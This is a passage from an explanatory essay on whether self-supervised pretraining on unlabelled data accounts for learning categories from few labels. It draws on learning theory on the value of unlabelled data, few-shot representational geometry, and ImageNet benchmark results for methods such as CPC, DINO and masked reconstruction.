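Deep networks were hard to train from random weights, and pretraining gave them a better starting point. Some of its early benefit may have come from this and had little to do with information in the unlabelled data. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write that the better starting point matters much less now, because later designs train well without it. But they consider pretraining's effect on generalisation very important, especially in language, where unlabelled text is plentiful.

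### LeCun's cake

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Facebook (later Meta), who compared intelligence to a cake. Muller and Beaudoin (2019), in *Neocortical plasticity*, quote him as saying that "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, as the cherry. LeCun later replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" because, he argued, these methods get far more feedback than supervised ones do, and they get it from the data, for example from the word that a network had to guess.

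In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), LeCun and Ishan Misra hypothesise that most of human and animal intelligence is background knowledge of how the world works, learned largely by observation in infancy. This would explain why small children can recognise cows after seeing a few drawings, and why people learn to drive in about 20 hours.

If "bulk" refers to the number of bits, the claim is almost certainly true but uninformative. Most of the bits in a video of a cow concern details such as the exact position of each blade of grass. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton accept that pretraining may extract all sorts of structure irrelevant to the eventual task. The driving example doesn't establish the more interesting claim that most *useful* knowledge comes from observation, because a learner driver has also had years of instruction, rewards and practice at moving around, and has been told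 the names of things.

### Comparison with the linguistic argument

The table shows where the pretraining argument follows the linguistic one and where it departs from it.

| | Linguistic argument | Pretraining argument |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Evidence of any kind that excludes the rival rules | Labels |
| What people do anyway | Form questions by the hierarchical rule | Recognise a category after a few examples |
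| What they need | A bias | A bias |
| Where it comes from | Innate knowledge | Earlier unlabelled experience |

As the first row shows, the linguistic argument already counts unlabelled speech as evidence, so pointing out that children have plenty of unlabelled data does not answer it. Pretraining can help with the question rule only if *other* sentences provide evidence about it. The Bayesian learner of Perfors and colleagues used this kind of indirect evidence.

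If they do, the pretraining argument removes the premise that a child could not have learned the bias earlier. It would still show only that children could have learned the bias, not that they did, because a child might have an innate bias and also enough experience to acquire the same one.

### A video game without familiar cues

An experiment with adults illustrates how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues asked people to play a simple game with ladders, enemies, a key and a door. Players finished it in about two minutes. The researchers then changed how the game looked while leaving the underlying problem the same. Some versions replaced the recognisable pictures with plain blocks of colour. Others made objects hard to tell from the background, or made things that behaved alike look different.

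Removing familiar cues could raise playing time from two minutes to more than 20. General expectations, such as that objects are worth attending to and that things that look the same behave the same, mattered a lot.

Since the underlying problem was the same, the extra time is a fair measure of how much the players' prior knowledge had helped them, but it doesn't show where that knowledge came from. People have to learn what a key is for, and they learn it from words and demonstrations as well as by looking. The tendency to pick out objects could be innate, or infants could acquire it by watching things move. Adults would need the same 20 minutes either way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control what a learner experiences from the start, which they can do with networks and some animals but not with people.

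### How much supervision people get

Hernandez-Garcia (2020) objects in *Rethinking supervised learning* that people receive much more supervision than the argument assumes. Parents point at things and name them. Adults who want to learn the names of trees ask an expert or use an app. Even zebra finches learning to sing rely on feedback from adult females as well as on imitation.

Some of the other examples involve no teacher. What we see usually changes slowly, so when a zebra turns its head, the learner can tell from successive views that two very different pictures show the same animal. Hernandez-Garcia counts this as an implicit supervised signal. But the signal is present in unlabelled input, and a self-supervised network can use it, so it supports the pretraining argument. Hernandez-Garcia also describes evolution as a pretrained model, with natural selection as the supervisor. This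 supports the nativist view, since what evolution provides is innate.

The names that parents give are more of a problem, though they still contain very little information. If a child hears 10 million words by the age of three and each is a label worth 10 bits, the total is 10⁸ bits, which the senses supply in about 17 minutes at Hinton's rate.

But a few labels can make a large difference to later learning. A two-year-old who recognises tractors after hearing one named may be drawing on all the names learned earlier, as Rule and Riesenhuber's network did, as well as on months of looking. Learning from so few labels is therefore weak evidence for unsupervised pretraining in particular.

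Younger infants are a better test. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020), in *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, focus on the first twelve months because this period is most similar to unsupervised machine learning. Three-month-olds can tell zebras from horses long before they know either word, which suggests that much useful structure is available without names.

### Biases in the unlabelled stage

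The other objection is that learning without labels requires biases too. Hernandez-Garcia writes that "purely unsupervised learning is an illusion", and cites two mathematical results. The first is the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning algorithms are equally good at classifying unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems. The second, by Locatello and colleagues in 2018, shows that we cannot separate the hidden causes of data without labels unless we make assumptions about both the model and the data.

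For example, if the unlabelled photographs form a perfectly round cloud when we plot stripes against grass, the cloud looks the same after we rotate the axes. We can't tell from it whether the hidden causes are stripes and grass or two mixtures of them.

Researchers often supply the missing assumptions themselves. When they train a network to give matching representations to two differently coloured versions of a photograph, they are in effect assuming that colour doesn't matter. This assumption helps the network recognise cars but makes it worse at distinguishing ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Hernandez-Garcia remarks that one could have called such methods "hyper-supervised".

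Brains seem to have comparable help. Muller and Beaudoin argue that the cortex can learn only from input with structure at particular scales of space and time, and that evolution has shaped the sense organs to provide such input. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues report that newborns prefer to look at top-heavy patterns, a bias that develops into a preference for faces within months. Newborns also prefer speech to other sounds, though this may be partly because of what they heard in the womb. Even simple biases like these can be useful. One computer-vision model was sensitive to moving things that set other things in motion, and it learned from video to recognise hands and the direction of a person's gaze.

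Defenders of pretraining can accept all this and reply that the initial biases may be much less specific than the knowledge they lead to. The digit network, for example, discovered that neighbouring pixels belong together without any built-in knowledge of the layout. But people had prepared its pictures, and this affected what it learned. A few detectors had learned that two inked pixels are never more than 20 rows apart, which was true only because someone had resized the digits.

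The evidence from the brain is mixed. Hinton points out that the cortex is similar in structure throughout, and that functions can move to other areas after early damage, which suggests that the cortex uses one general learning algorithm. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues mention that the visual cortex of people born blind can take on other tasks, but also that an infant's brain already has a pattern of connections very similar to an adult's.

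I think it follows that pretraining can at best replace specific innate knowledge with less specific innate biases, and that the dispute with nativists is about how specific those biases have to be.

### What an explanation would require

A network that learned to recognise zebras from one label would not by itself explain how children do it. Researchers would first have to show that pretraining is sufficient. The pretrained network must succeed with few labels, and the same network without pretraining must do clearly worse. Otherwise, the architecture or the training method could be responsible. Some famous successes don't meet this standard. SEER, a vision network that Meta AI presents as evidence for self-supervised learning, reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet only after fine-tuning on that collection's more than one million labelled images.

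The network must also learn from a realistic amount of data. SEER's pretraining used a billion Instagram pictures. At one picture a second, a child would need 32 years to see them all, and what a child sees is also less varied, since successive glances are usually similar. A network trained on more data than a child receives can still show that unlabelled data reduces the need for labels, but not that a child's unlabelled data would be enough.

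Finally, a network that learned as people do should make the same kinds of errors. Hernandez-Garcia notes that we are much worse at recognising faces when they are upside down, probably because we rarely see them that way. People also need a lot of practice to recognise Greebles, a family of invented objects, from different viewpoints. High accuracy alone is not enough to show that a network learned as we do, because a learner with the stripes rule and one with the grass rule would both get full marks on a test where every zebra stood in dry grass and every horse on a lawn.

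## When unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed

Learning theorists have made precise the premise that the structure of unlabelled input is informative about the labels. They treat each labelled example as an input x with a label y, and split the probability of meeting the pair into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is how often each input occurs, such as how often a photograph shows a faintly striped animal on a lawn. The second, p(y|x), is the probability of each label given the input, such as the probability that this animal is a zebra. Unlabelled photographs are samples from p(x) only. They help predict labels only if p(x) and p(y|x) are connected, and the learner has to know or assume the connection, because unlabelled photographs don't show it.

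In the standard mathematical model of learning, called PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), a learner must cope with every distribution of inputs and every rule in a given class. Balcan and Blum (2005) describe this as a "complete disconnect" between the distribution and the rule. If the inputs are spread evenly over a known range, for instance, unlabelled examples are useless because the learner could generate them itself.

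### Ten clusters

Suppose that photographs of animals fall into ten equally common clusters, and that each cluster contains one species. A learner has seen enough unlabelled photographs to know exactly where the clusters are, and it knows that each holds a single species, but it has no names for them. A teacher then labels photographs at random. When the learner has named k clusters, the next label has a chance of (10 − k)/10 of naming a new one, so the next new name takes 10/(10 − k) labels on average. The total is

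10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/1 ≈ 29.3

The last cluster takes ten random labels on average. A learner that can choose which photographs the teacher labels needs only ten labels in all, one from each cluster. Random labelling also needs fewer labels if some mistakes are acceptable, since 22 are enough to name 90% of the clusters on average.

How much of this is due to the unlabelled photographs depends on the gaps between the clusters. If the clusters are compact and very far apart, a learner can ignore unlabelled data and give each new animal the name of the nearest labelled one. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, argue that such data help only when the gaps are too narrow to show up in the labelled examples but wide enough to show up in the unlabelled ones. A hundred points scattered over a square one metre wide lie roughly ten centimetres apart, while a million lie about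 a millimetre apart. A winding gap one centimetre wide is therefore clearly visible only with the million points.

Now suppose the teacher wants to know whether each animal is young or old, and every cluster contains both, with the boundary running through its middle. The photographs are the same, so p(x) has not changed. But a learner that assumes everything in a cluster has the same label will be wrong half the time, however many labels it gets. Without that assumption, it has to find ten boundaries, and it can't work out where they lie from the positions of the clusters. The unlabelled photographs then reduce the number of labels needed only by the small amount that is possible without any assumption about the labels.

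### How much p(x) is worth by itself

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál calculated this saving for the simplest kind of boundary, a threshold on a single number. Suppose animals up to a certain height are young and taller ones are old. One learner has only labelled animals, and puts the threshold at the height of the tallest one labelled "young". The other is also given the exact distribution of heights, p(x), which is equivalent to having infinitely many unlabelled animals. It puts the threshold between the tallest "young" animal and the shortest "old" one, at the height that divides all animals in that gap into two equal halves.

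To get the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the first learner needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels and the second at most ln(2/δ)/(2ε). For an error of 1% with 99% confidence, these bounds are 461 and 265 labels. No learner can do much better than the second one in the worst case, so perfect knowledge of p(x) saves at most about half the labels.

Ben-David and colleagues argue that a distribution with clear clumps is no more useful for learning a threshold than an even one. We can stretch the crowded parts of the height scale and squeeze the empty ones until the animals are spread evenly, and a threshold on the old scale is still a threshold on the new one. Every smooth distribution is therefore exactly as hard as the even one, as long as the threshold could be anywhere.

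One conjecture was that knowing p(x), the distribution of inputs, never reduces the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, whatever the class of rules. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) disproved this in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* by constructing a class that a learner who knows p(x) can learn from few labels. For any learner without that knowledge, and any number of labels, there is a distribution on which it does hardly better than guessing. Knowing p(x) can help because it lets the learner work out which rules differ in practice. If striped animals never stand on lawns, then "striped" and "striped and not on a lawn" are effectively the same rule, and the learner needs no labels to tell them apart. The size of the benefit depends on the class. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) proves that there is a gap between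 learners with and without knowledge of p(x) for rules that copy a single yes/no feature of the input, but no gap when every possible rule is allowed.

Real learners never know p(x) exactly, and two distributions can look alike in any sample of realistic size even though a strategy that suits one fails on the other. In *Relatively Smart II*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) therefore require a general learner to match only those specialised strategies whose success one could verify from unlabelled data. If a specialised strategy needs m labels, a general learner without extra unlabelled data may need about m². With about m² unlabelled examples as well, m labels are enough, though with a somewhat larger error. For example, if the specialised strategy needs 100 labels, the general learner could use 100 labels and about 10,000 unlabelled examples instead of about 10,000 labels.

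Nobody knows how to run this learner efficiently. Dughmi and Pour also consider methods that can explore the class of rules only by repeatedly asking which rule best fits some set of labelled examples. They proved that such a method cannot substantially reduce the number of labels needed with any reasonable number of requests, even if it knows p(x) exactly. In their proof, they hide one arbitrary rule among many nearly constant ones. A learner that knew the hidden rule would have only a few candidates to choose from, but the requests almost never reveal it. This is a worst case, and there is no reason to think that the rules for labelling photographs of animals are so well hidden. But the result shows that unlabelled data can contain enough information to replace labels even when a learner has no feasible way to use it.

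### Assumptions that connect inputs and labels

Practical methods reduce the number of labels needed further because they assume a connection between the distribution of inputs and their labels. *On Minimal Variations for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Cabannes, Bietti and Balestriero, 2022) describes two common versions of this assumption. The cluster assumption is that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. Where clusters touch, researchers use the weaker assumption of low-density separation, which is that boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs.

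Low-density separation can fail even when each class forms a single group. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, two equally common groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. If horses have an average stripes score of 0 and zebras an average of 2, the best threshold is 1, which misclassifies about 16% of the animals. But the groups overlap so much that their combined distribution has a single peak, at exactly 1, so a learner that puts its boundary where data are sparse would avoid the best threshold. With averages of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the combined distribution does dip between the groups, but a threshold at the dip makes about a quarter more errors than the best one.

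Unlabelled data can help in the first example if the learner makes a stronger assumption, that there are two equally common groups, each normal with a standard deviation of 1. Only one pair of averages, 0 and 2, could then have produced the hump. With enough unlabelled animals, the learner can estimate these averages and put its threshold at 1. It then needs labels only to find out which side the zebras are on. A single label gives the wrong answer 16% of the time, the majority of three labels 6.8%, and the majority of five 3.1%.

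In the mid-1990s, Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover proved that this fast improvement is general. If the learner knows everything about the mixture of groups except their names, its error approaches the lowest possible error exponentially fast as labels are added. The result requires that the mixture be identifiable, meaning that no other combination of groups of the assumed kind would produce the same p(x). It also requires that the groups be of that kind. If they aren't, more unlabelled data can make the learner more certain of a wrong boundary.

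The direction of cause and effect gives some guidance on when to expect a connection between p(x) and p(y|x). In 2012, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues argued that if x causes y, the two are usually independent of each other. For example, rainfall affects crop yields, but the frequency of rain depends on the weather and a crop's response to rain depends on its biology. Rainfall records alone therefore don't help in learning the response. If y causes x, however, p(x) is a mixture of the effects of different causes, and its shape can help identify those causes. Photographs of animals fit this second case because an animal's species affects its appearance, as with a zebra's stripes.

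Schölkopf and colleagues reviewed published experiments and found broadly the pattern they expected, with no clear benefit from unlabelled data on problems where the input was the cause. The collection was small, and it is sometimes debatable whether the input is the cause or the effect. For example, a zebra causes the stripes in its photograph, but the photograph causes a person to label it "zebra". The prediction also assumes, without proof, that the two factors are independent in nature.

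### Hidden causes that nobody can separate

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot identify the separate causes that produced the inputs, even if those causes vary independently. A learner therefore cannot rely on recovering the causes one by one and then using labels to learn which of them matters. The round cloud of stripes and grass was the simplest case, but the argument extends to other independent causes. If we stretch the scale of each cause until its values follow the same normal distribution, the cloud becomes round. We can then rotate it and undo the stretching. Each new number depends on several of the original causes, but the new numbers together have the same distribution as the old ones, so a model that builds the data from them will produce the same p(x).

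The theorem matters less for label efficiency than it seems to. If we rotate the representations of the zebra and the horse from the earlier example, gradient descent finds a boundary rotated by the same angle and classifies every animal as before. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, could classify some animals differently. The theorem's importance therefore depends on whether the learner using the representation relies on each number corresponding to one cause. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and found no clear evidence that separating the causes better reduced the number of labels needed for later tasks.

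### A bound for pretraining

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, proved a general result about learning in two stages. They assume that the input x and the label y are connected only through a hidden representation z, so that once we know z, the input contains no further information about the label. In the first stage, the learner chooses the model of the inputs that makes m unlabelled examples most probable. In the second, it keeps that model fixed and uses n labelled examples to choose a predictor on top of it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

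excess error ≤ 2Rₙ + 12κL √(ln(2N/δ)/m) + 2L √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)

The symbols mean the following:

- The excess error is how much worse the learner does than the best possible predictor.
- Rₙ measures how flexible the second-stage predictors are, by how well they could fit random noise on n examples. It shrinks as n grows.
- L is the largest possible loss on one example.
- N measures the variety of input models that the first stage has to choose from. It is the number of functions needed to approximate all of them to within 1/m.
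- κ measures how strongly mistakes about p(x) turn into mistakes about the relation between x and z.

The bound depends on the connection between inputs and labels through κ. Suppose the inputs form a round cloud and z is a fixed but unknown weighted sum of each input's coordinates. The cloud looks the same whatever the weights are, so a learner cannot infer anything about z from unlabelled data. In this case κ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. If κ is finite, a learner that gets p(x) right also gets z right, apart from differences that the second stage can undo. These can include the rotations that made separating hidden causes impossible.

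Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is √(C₁/m) + √(C₂/n), where m is the number of unlabelled examples, n is the number of labelled examples, C₁ is the complexity of the input models and C₂ is the complexity of the predictors. Learning from labels alone gives √(C₃/n), where C₃ is the complexity of both together. Pretraining learns the input model from unlabelled data, so the labels are needed only to learn the predictor. This helps if m is much larger than n and C₂ is small compared with C₃.

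For K round clusters in d dimensions, the two bounds are √(dK/m) + √(K/n) with pretraining and √(dK/n) without. Take 10 clusters in 100 dimensions, a million unlabelled examples and 1,000 labelled ones. The pretraining bound is 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13, and the bound for labels alone is 1. It would take about 58,000 labels to bring the second down to 0.13. (These are not predicted error rates, because the formulas leave out constants.)

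This example is less convincing than it looks because it compares two guarantees, not two learners. The proof requires the cluster centres to be about 1,500 units apart, while a typical point lies only 10 units from its own centre. With gaps this wide, a learner could give each new point the label of the nearest labelled point, without using unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues had already warned that a learner without unlabelled data can often exploit the same prior knowledge. They also showed that under one strong version of the cluster assumption, unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of d. For raw photographs with 196,608 numbers each, this limit still allows a large reduction.

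A second example from Ge and colleagues is more persuasive. Suppose 10 hidden factors produce 1,000 noisy measurements, and we want to predict a weighted sum of the factors. Ordinary linear regression has to estimate 1,000 weights, so its error with n labels scales as 1,000/n. This guarantee is useless with 200 labels, because there are more weights than examples. A pretrained learner first finds the factors from m unlabelled examples and then estimates only 10 weights. Its error scales as 1,000/m + 10/n, which is 0.051 with a million unlabelled examples and 200 labels.

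The theorem concerns only label efficiency. If all million examples had labels, the error of ordinary regression would scale as 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001, and pretraining would bring no further improvement, as in the embryo experiments.

The factors must also have a noticeable effect on the measurements. The bound contains the inverse fourth power of the weakest factor's strength, so if that factor becomes ten times weaker, the guarantee can require thousands of times as many unlabelled examples. A factor can be crucial for predicting the label yet barely affect the measurements, and pretraining is then a poor way to find it.

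### Altered copies as prior knowledge

Self-supervised training that matches altered copies of a picture doesn't wait for the data to supply the connection. Contrastive learning, a common version, also pushes the representations of different pictures apart. The alterations, such as crops and colour changes, are called augmentations. Cabannes and colleagues write the core of such methods as a quantity to minimise, the average of

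‖φ(altered x) − φ(x)‖²

where φ(x) is the representation of x. A network could reduce this to zero by giving every picture the same representation, so training also requires the outputs to vary and not to duplicate each other.

In the zebra and horse example, suppose the unlabelled photographs have a variance of 1 in every direction when we plot stripes x₁ against grass x₂. Let the representation be one number, φ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For φ to have a variance of 1, the weights must satisfy w₁² + w₂² = 1. We make altered copies of the photographs by adding a random amount to x₂ and leaving x₁ unchanged. This changes φ by w₂ times that amount, so the size of the change is smallest when w₂ = 0, which makes φ equal to x₁ or −x₁.

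A single labelled zebra at (2, 1) determines the sign of φ, and we then classify the faintly striped animal on the lawn, at (1, −3), as a zebra. If we instead alter the stripes and keep the grass fixed, φ becomes x₂ or −x₂, and we classify the same animal as a horse.

The photographs were the same both times, and their round cloud could not have favoured either rule, so all the useful information came from the choice of what to alter. Declaring two altered copies "the same" uses prior knowledge about p(y|x), namely that the alteration does not change the label. Ge and colleagues make this explicit in their theory of contrastive learning, where each unlabelled example is a pair of inputs with a tag that indicates whether the two are similar. They count the tag as "side information". Supplying the tags does not require anyone to name the animals, but in practice it depends on the researcher's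 choice of augmentations.

Augmentations connect altered copies of one photograph, but a learner has to group photographs of different zebras. In 2021, Jeff HaoChen and colleagues proposed that similar crops can connect them. A close crop of one zebra's flank can look almost the same as a crop of another's, so a chain of such crops can link many zebras even if no single alteration turns one animal into another. If there are many such links within a species and few between species, the representation separates the species and a linear probe needs few labels.

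Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues objected in 2022 that altered copies of different photographs rarely coincide, so chains of matching copies can link photographs only if the network already treats similar pictures alike. Whether it does depends on its architecture and training. They showed that theories that ignore these influences can give uninformative guarantees for methods that work well.

A small experiment by Cabannes and colleagues shows how well pretraining can work when the prior knowledge is right. The data were points on a plane in two interlocking crescents, and the altered copies were the same points with random noise added. Each crescent was divided into an upper and a lower half, and a linear probe on the resulting representation identified which of the four halves a point came from with 96% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. But the researchers had matched the amount of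 noise to the width of the crescents. If the noise had been strong enough to move a point from one crescent to the other, the training would have treated the two crescents as the same.

### The geometry of learning from a few examples

None of these results describes what a representation must look like for one or two labels to be enough. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked this out for a very simple learner. It averages the representations of the m labelled examples of each category and gives a new picture the name of the nearer average. The pictures of each category form a cloud of points, and the theory treats the cloud as an ellipsoid. The probability of misclassifying a picture of category a, when the alternative is b, is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio

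SNR = ½ [s + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(Dm) + o_b/m + o_a)

Its terms measure four properties of the clouds:

- Signal (s) is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, divided by R_a². R_a is the typical distance of a picture in category a from its centre, and R_b is the same for category b.
- Bias, (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m, is negative if cloud a is the wider one. Pictures from a wide cloud are far from one another, so they can end up closer to an example of the compact category.
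- Dimension (D) is roughly the number of directions in which cloud a varies. If the radii along its axes are R₁, R₂ and so on, D = (ΣRᵢ²)²/ΣRᵢ⁴, which equals 35 when the cloud varies equally in 35 directions.
- Overlap (o_a and o_b) measures how much each cloud varies along the line between the two centres.

For a numerical case, take two clouds of equal size, so that the bias is zero, with s = 0.7 and both overlaps equal to 0.015. The formula gives these accuracies:

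| Labelled examples per category | D = 12 | D = 35 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Unlimited | 99.8% | 99.8% |

A signal of 0.7 puts the centres only 0.84 typical radii apart, so most pictures are further from their own centre than the two centres are from each other. One example still suffices because distances become predictable when a cloud varies in many directions. The squared distance between two zebra pictures is about 2 in units of R_a², and between a zebra and a horse about 2.7. Chance variation often hides this difference when there are few dimensions, but mostly averages out when there are many. Extra examples also average out this variation, so high dimension no longer helps when labels are plentiful. More labels don't remove the overlap term o_a, because it comes from the new picture rather than the examples.

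The formula keeps only the largest terms and is least accurate for one or two examples. Kishida reviewed the derivation in a student project, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, and also found in simulations that the error with very many examples fell below the predicted limit.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on a network that had learned 1,000 categories of photograph. They had the simple learner distinguish every pair of 1,000 new categories. It was right 92.0% of the time with one example of each category and 98.6% with five. With an untrained network, five examples gave about 56%. The formula predicted well which pairs would be difficult, including some where the learner recognised one category much more often than the other. For one pair of flowers, it recognised one kind 87% of the time and the other only 44%, below the 50% expected by chance.

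That network had learned its original categories from labels, so its success is not evidence for unsupervised pretraining. Sorscher and colleagues report that networks trained without category labels, including one trained by contrastive learning, also did well and had similar geometry. The theory is not evidence for either kind of training, because it applies to the clouds however the representation came about.

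It also applies to brains. Using recordings from 168 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, an area at the top of the visual system, the simple learner told pairs of artificial objects apart with 84% accuracy after five examples. The clouds had a dimension of about 12 there, compared with about 35 in the network. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that regions of the human visual cortex differed in accuracy mainly because the centres of the clouds were further apart in some regions than in others. In most layers of artificial networks, accuracy differed because of the clouds' dimension. A network can therefore match a brain's accuracy with few labels even if its representation is organised differently.

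Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), however, explain in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that a layer of neurons can keep fewer familiar categories apart as the clouds spread over more dimensions. The representation that makes it easiest to learn a new animal from one picture is therefore not the one that can keep the most familiar animals apart.

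## Image recognition with few labels after training without labels

Networks trained on unlabelled photographs can now learn a new category from a handful of labelled pictures. The training methods differ in what the network has to predict, and this difference matters most when there are the fewest labels.

### What the networks have to predict

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains a network to predict one part of a picture from another part. Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, used it as follows:

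1. Cut a photograph into a grid of overlapping patches.
2. Use an encoder network to turn each patch into a representation z.
3. Use a second network to combine the representations above a certain row into a summary.
4. Multiply the summary by a learned matrix to get a prediction ẑ of a patch further down.
5. Compare the prediction with the right patch and with many wrong ones, taken from elsewhere in the same picture and from other pictures.

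The loss for one prediction is

−log [exp(ẑ·z) / (exp(ẑ·z) + Σ exp(ẑ·zₗ))]

where z is the right patch, the zₗ are the wrong ones, and ẑ·z is a score that is high when prediction and patch match. Suppose the summary covers a zebra's back, and the candidates are the zebra's leg, a car wheel and some sky. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the leg gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e + 1) = 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the network gave every patch the same representation, each candidate would get a probability of one third and the loss would be 1.10. To do better, the network has to represent whatever the top of a picture reveals about the bottom, and the kind of animal is a large part of that.

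Joint embedding trains a network to match two altered copies of a whole photograph. In the contrastive version, the loss has the same form as in CPC, with the second copy as the right answer and other photographs as the wrong ones. The network must find something that survives the alterations and distinguishes this photograph from the others. It could use an animal's stripes, but it could also use dry grass if the grass fills the background of both crops.

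Masked reconstruction hides most of the picture, often 75% of the patches, and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. To do this, the network has to learn how objects continue beyond their visible parts, such as where a half-hidden zebra's legs must be. But the loss gives every missing pixel equal weight, so a background pixel matters as much as one on the animal. Some versions, such as data2vec, predict a representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels.

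Self-distillation does without wrong answers. DINO, a line of models that Meta began in 2021, uses two copies of a network called the student and the teacher, although no person teaches either of them:

1. Take two large crops and eight small ones from a photograph, and change their colours at random.
2. Run the teacher on the large crops and the student on all of them. Each turns a crop into probabilities over a very large number of unnamed categories.
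3. Adjust the student so that its probabilities for one crop match the teacher's for another crop of the same photograph.
4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, which makes the teacher a running average of past students.

According to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), small crops in the usual recipe cover between 5% and 32% of the picture. The student may therefore receive only an ear and have to match what the teacher computed from most of the zebra, so it has to learn which parts go with which wholes. Their outputs would also match if both networks put every picture in the same category. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by spreading the teacher's outputs over the categories and pushing the representations of different pictures apart. It also trains the student to predict the teacher's representations of patches hidden from the student, so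 the latest DINO model combines self-distillation with masking.

DINO networks seem to pick out objects particularly well. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) compares the regions that a network weights most heavily with the true outlines of the objects. The overlap was 45.9% for a DINO network and 27.3% for a network of the same type trained with labels on the same photographs. Training with labels may lead to less overlap because a network can learn to name a zebra from a patch of stripes, without picking out the whole animal.

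### Thirteen labels per category, then one

Hénaff and colleagues proposed that people can learn from few examples because their representations make the variation in natural images more predictable, and that artificial networks with predictable representations might learn as efficiently. One reason to think so is that human vision seems to turn the complicated changes in a natural video into straighter paths, which the label-trained networks of the time did not do.

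To test the idea, they trained a CPC encoder on all 1.28 million ImageNet images without labels. They then added a classifier, trained it with between 1% and 100% of the labels, and fine-tuned the whole network. For comparison, they trained networks on the labelled images alone and kept the best of four designs, tuned for scarce labels.

| Share of labels | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
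| Labels only | 23.1% | 50.6% | 62.5% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| CPC, then labels | 52.7% | 68.1% | 73.1% | 81.2% | 83.4% |

With 1% of the labels, about 13 pictures per category, the pretrained network did better than the network without pretraining did with 5%. With half the labels, it did better than the network without pretraining did with all of them. Pretraining thus reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. With 1% of the labels, the pretrained network's top five guesses included the right category for 78.3% of pictures, compared with 44.1% without pretraining.

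This was a large gain in label efficiency, but the network still learned much less efficiently than a human. It misclassified almost half of the new pictures after 13 labelled examples of each category, even though it had first seen more than a million unlabelled photographs of the same categories. Google researchers published SimCLRv2, an early joint-embedding system, in the same year.

By 2024, one label per category was enough for a better result. In *MIM-Refiner*, Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024) compared large networks that were all trained on the ImageNet photographs without labels. The columns give the approximate number of labelled pictures per category.

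| Training without labels | 1 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 128 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Masked pixels (MAE) | 14.3% | 34.9% | 56.9% | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| Masked representations (data2vec 2.0) | 24.1% | 58.8% | 72.1% | 75.1% | 81.5% |
| Self-distillation with masking (iBOT) | 48.5% | 58.2% | 66.5% | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| data2vec 2.0, then joint embedding | 61.7% | 69.6% | 73.9% | 78.1% | 82.1% |

The first and third networks are equally accurate with 128 labels per category, but the third is more than three times as accurate with one label, so a single figure can't summarize label efficiency. The method in the last row adds a short stage of joint embedding, in which the network moves each photograph's representation towards that of its nearest neighbour among other recent photographs. A larger version reached 64.2% accuracy with one label per category, beating the previous record of 63.6%, set by a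 network pretrained on about 2,000 times as many pictures.

Alkin and colleagues convincingly explain why reconstruction does so badly with one label. A masked-reconstruction network consists of a large encoder and a small decoder that draws the missing pixels. In big models the decoder is too small to do this alone, so the last layers of the encoder do part of the drawing. This makes their representations poor for recognition, and the best ones for that task are in the middle of the network. Fine-tuning with many labels can repair the last layers, but if the network stays frozen, reconstruction remains at a disadvantage even with all the labels. *ViTAMINS* (2026) reports 68.0% accuracy for a linear probe on a medium-sized reconstruction network and 81.8% for a network of the same size trained with labels.

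The theory of clusters fits these results well. Alkin and colleagues grouped photographs into clusters by their representations, without using labels, and then measured how well the clusters matched the 1,000 categories. The match was 10.5% for data2vec 2.0 and rose to 67.4% after the joint-embedding stage. With clusters this close to the categories, the network needs little more than a name for each cluster, so 61.7% accuracy with one label per category is close to what one would expect.

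These networks need more labels to make finer distinctions. On a collection of plant and animal species, the best of them reached only 22.5% accuracy with one labelled picture per species, 63.5% with five and 76.5% with ten. Its pretraining on ImageNet had given it much less practice at telling similar species apart.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

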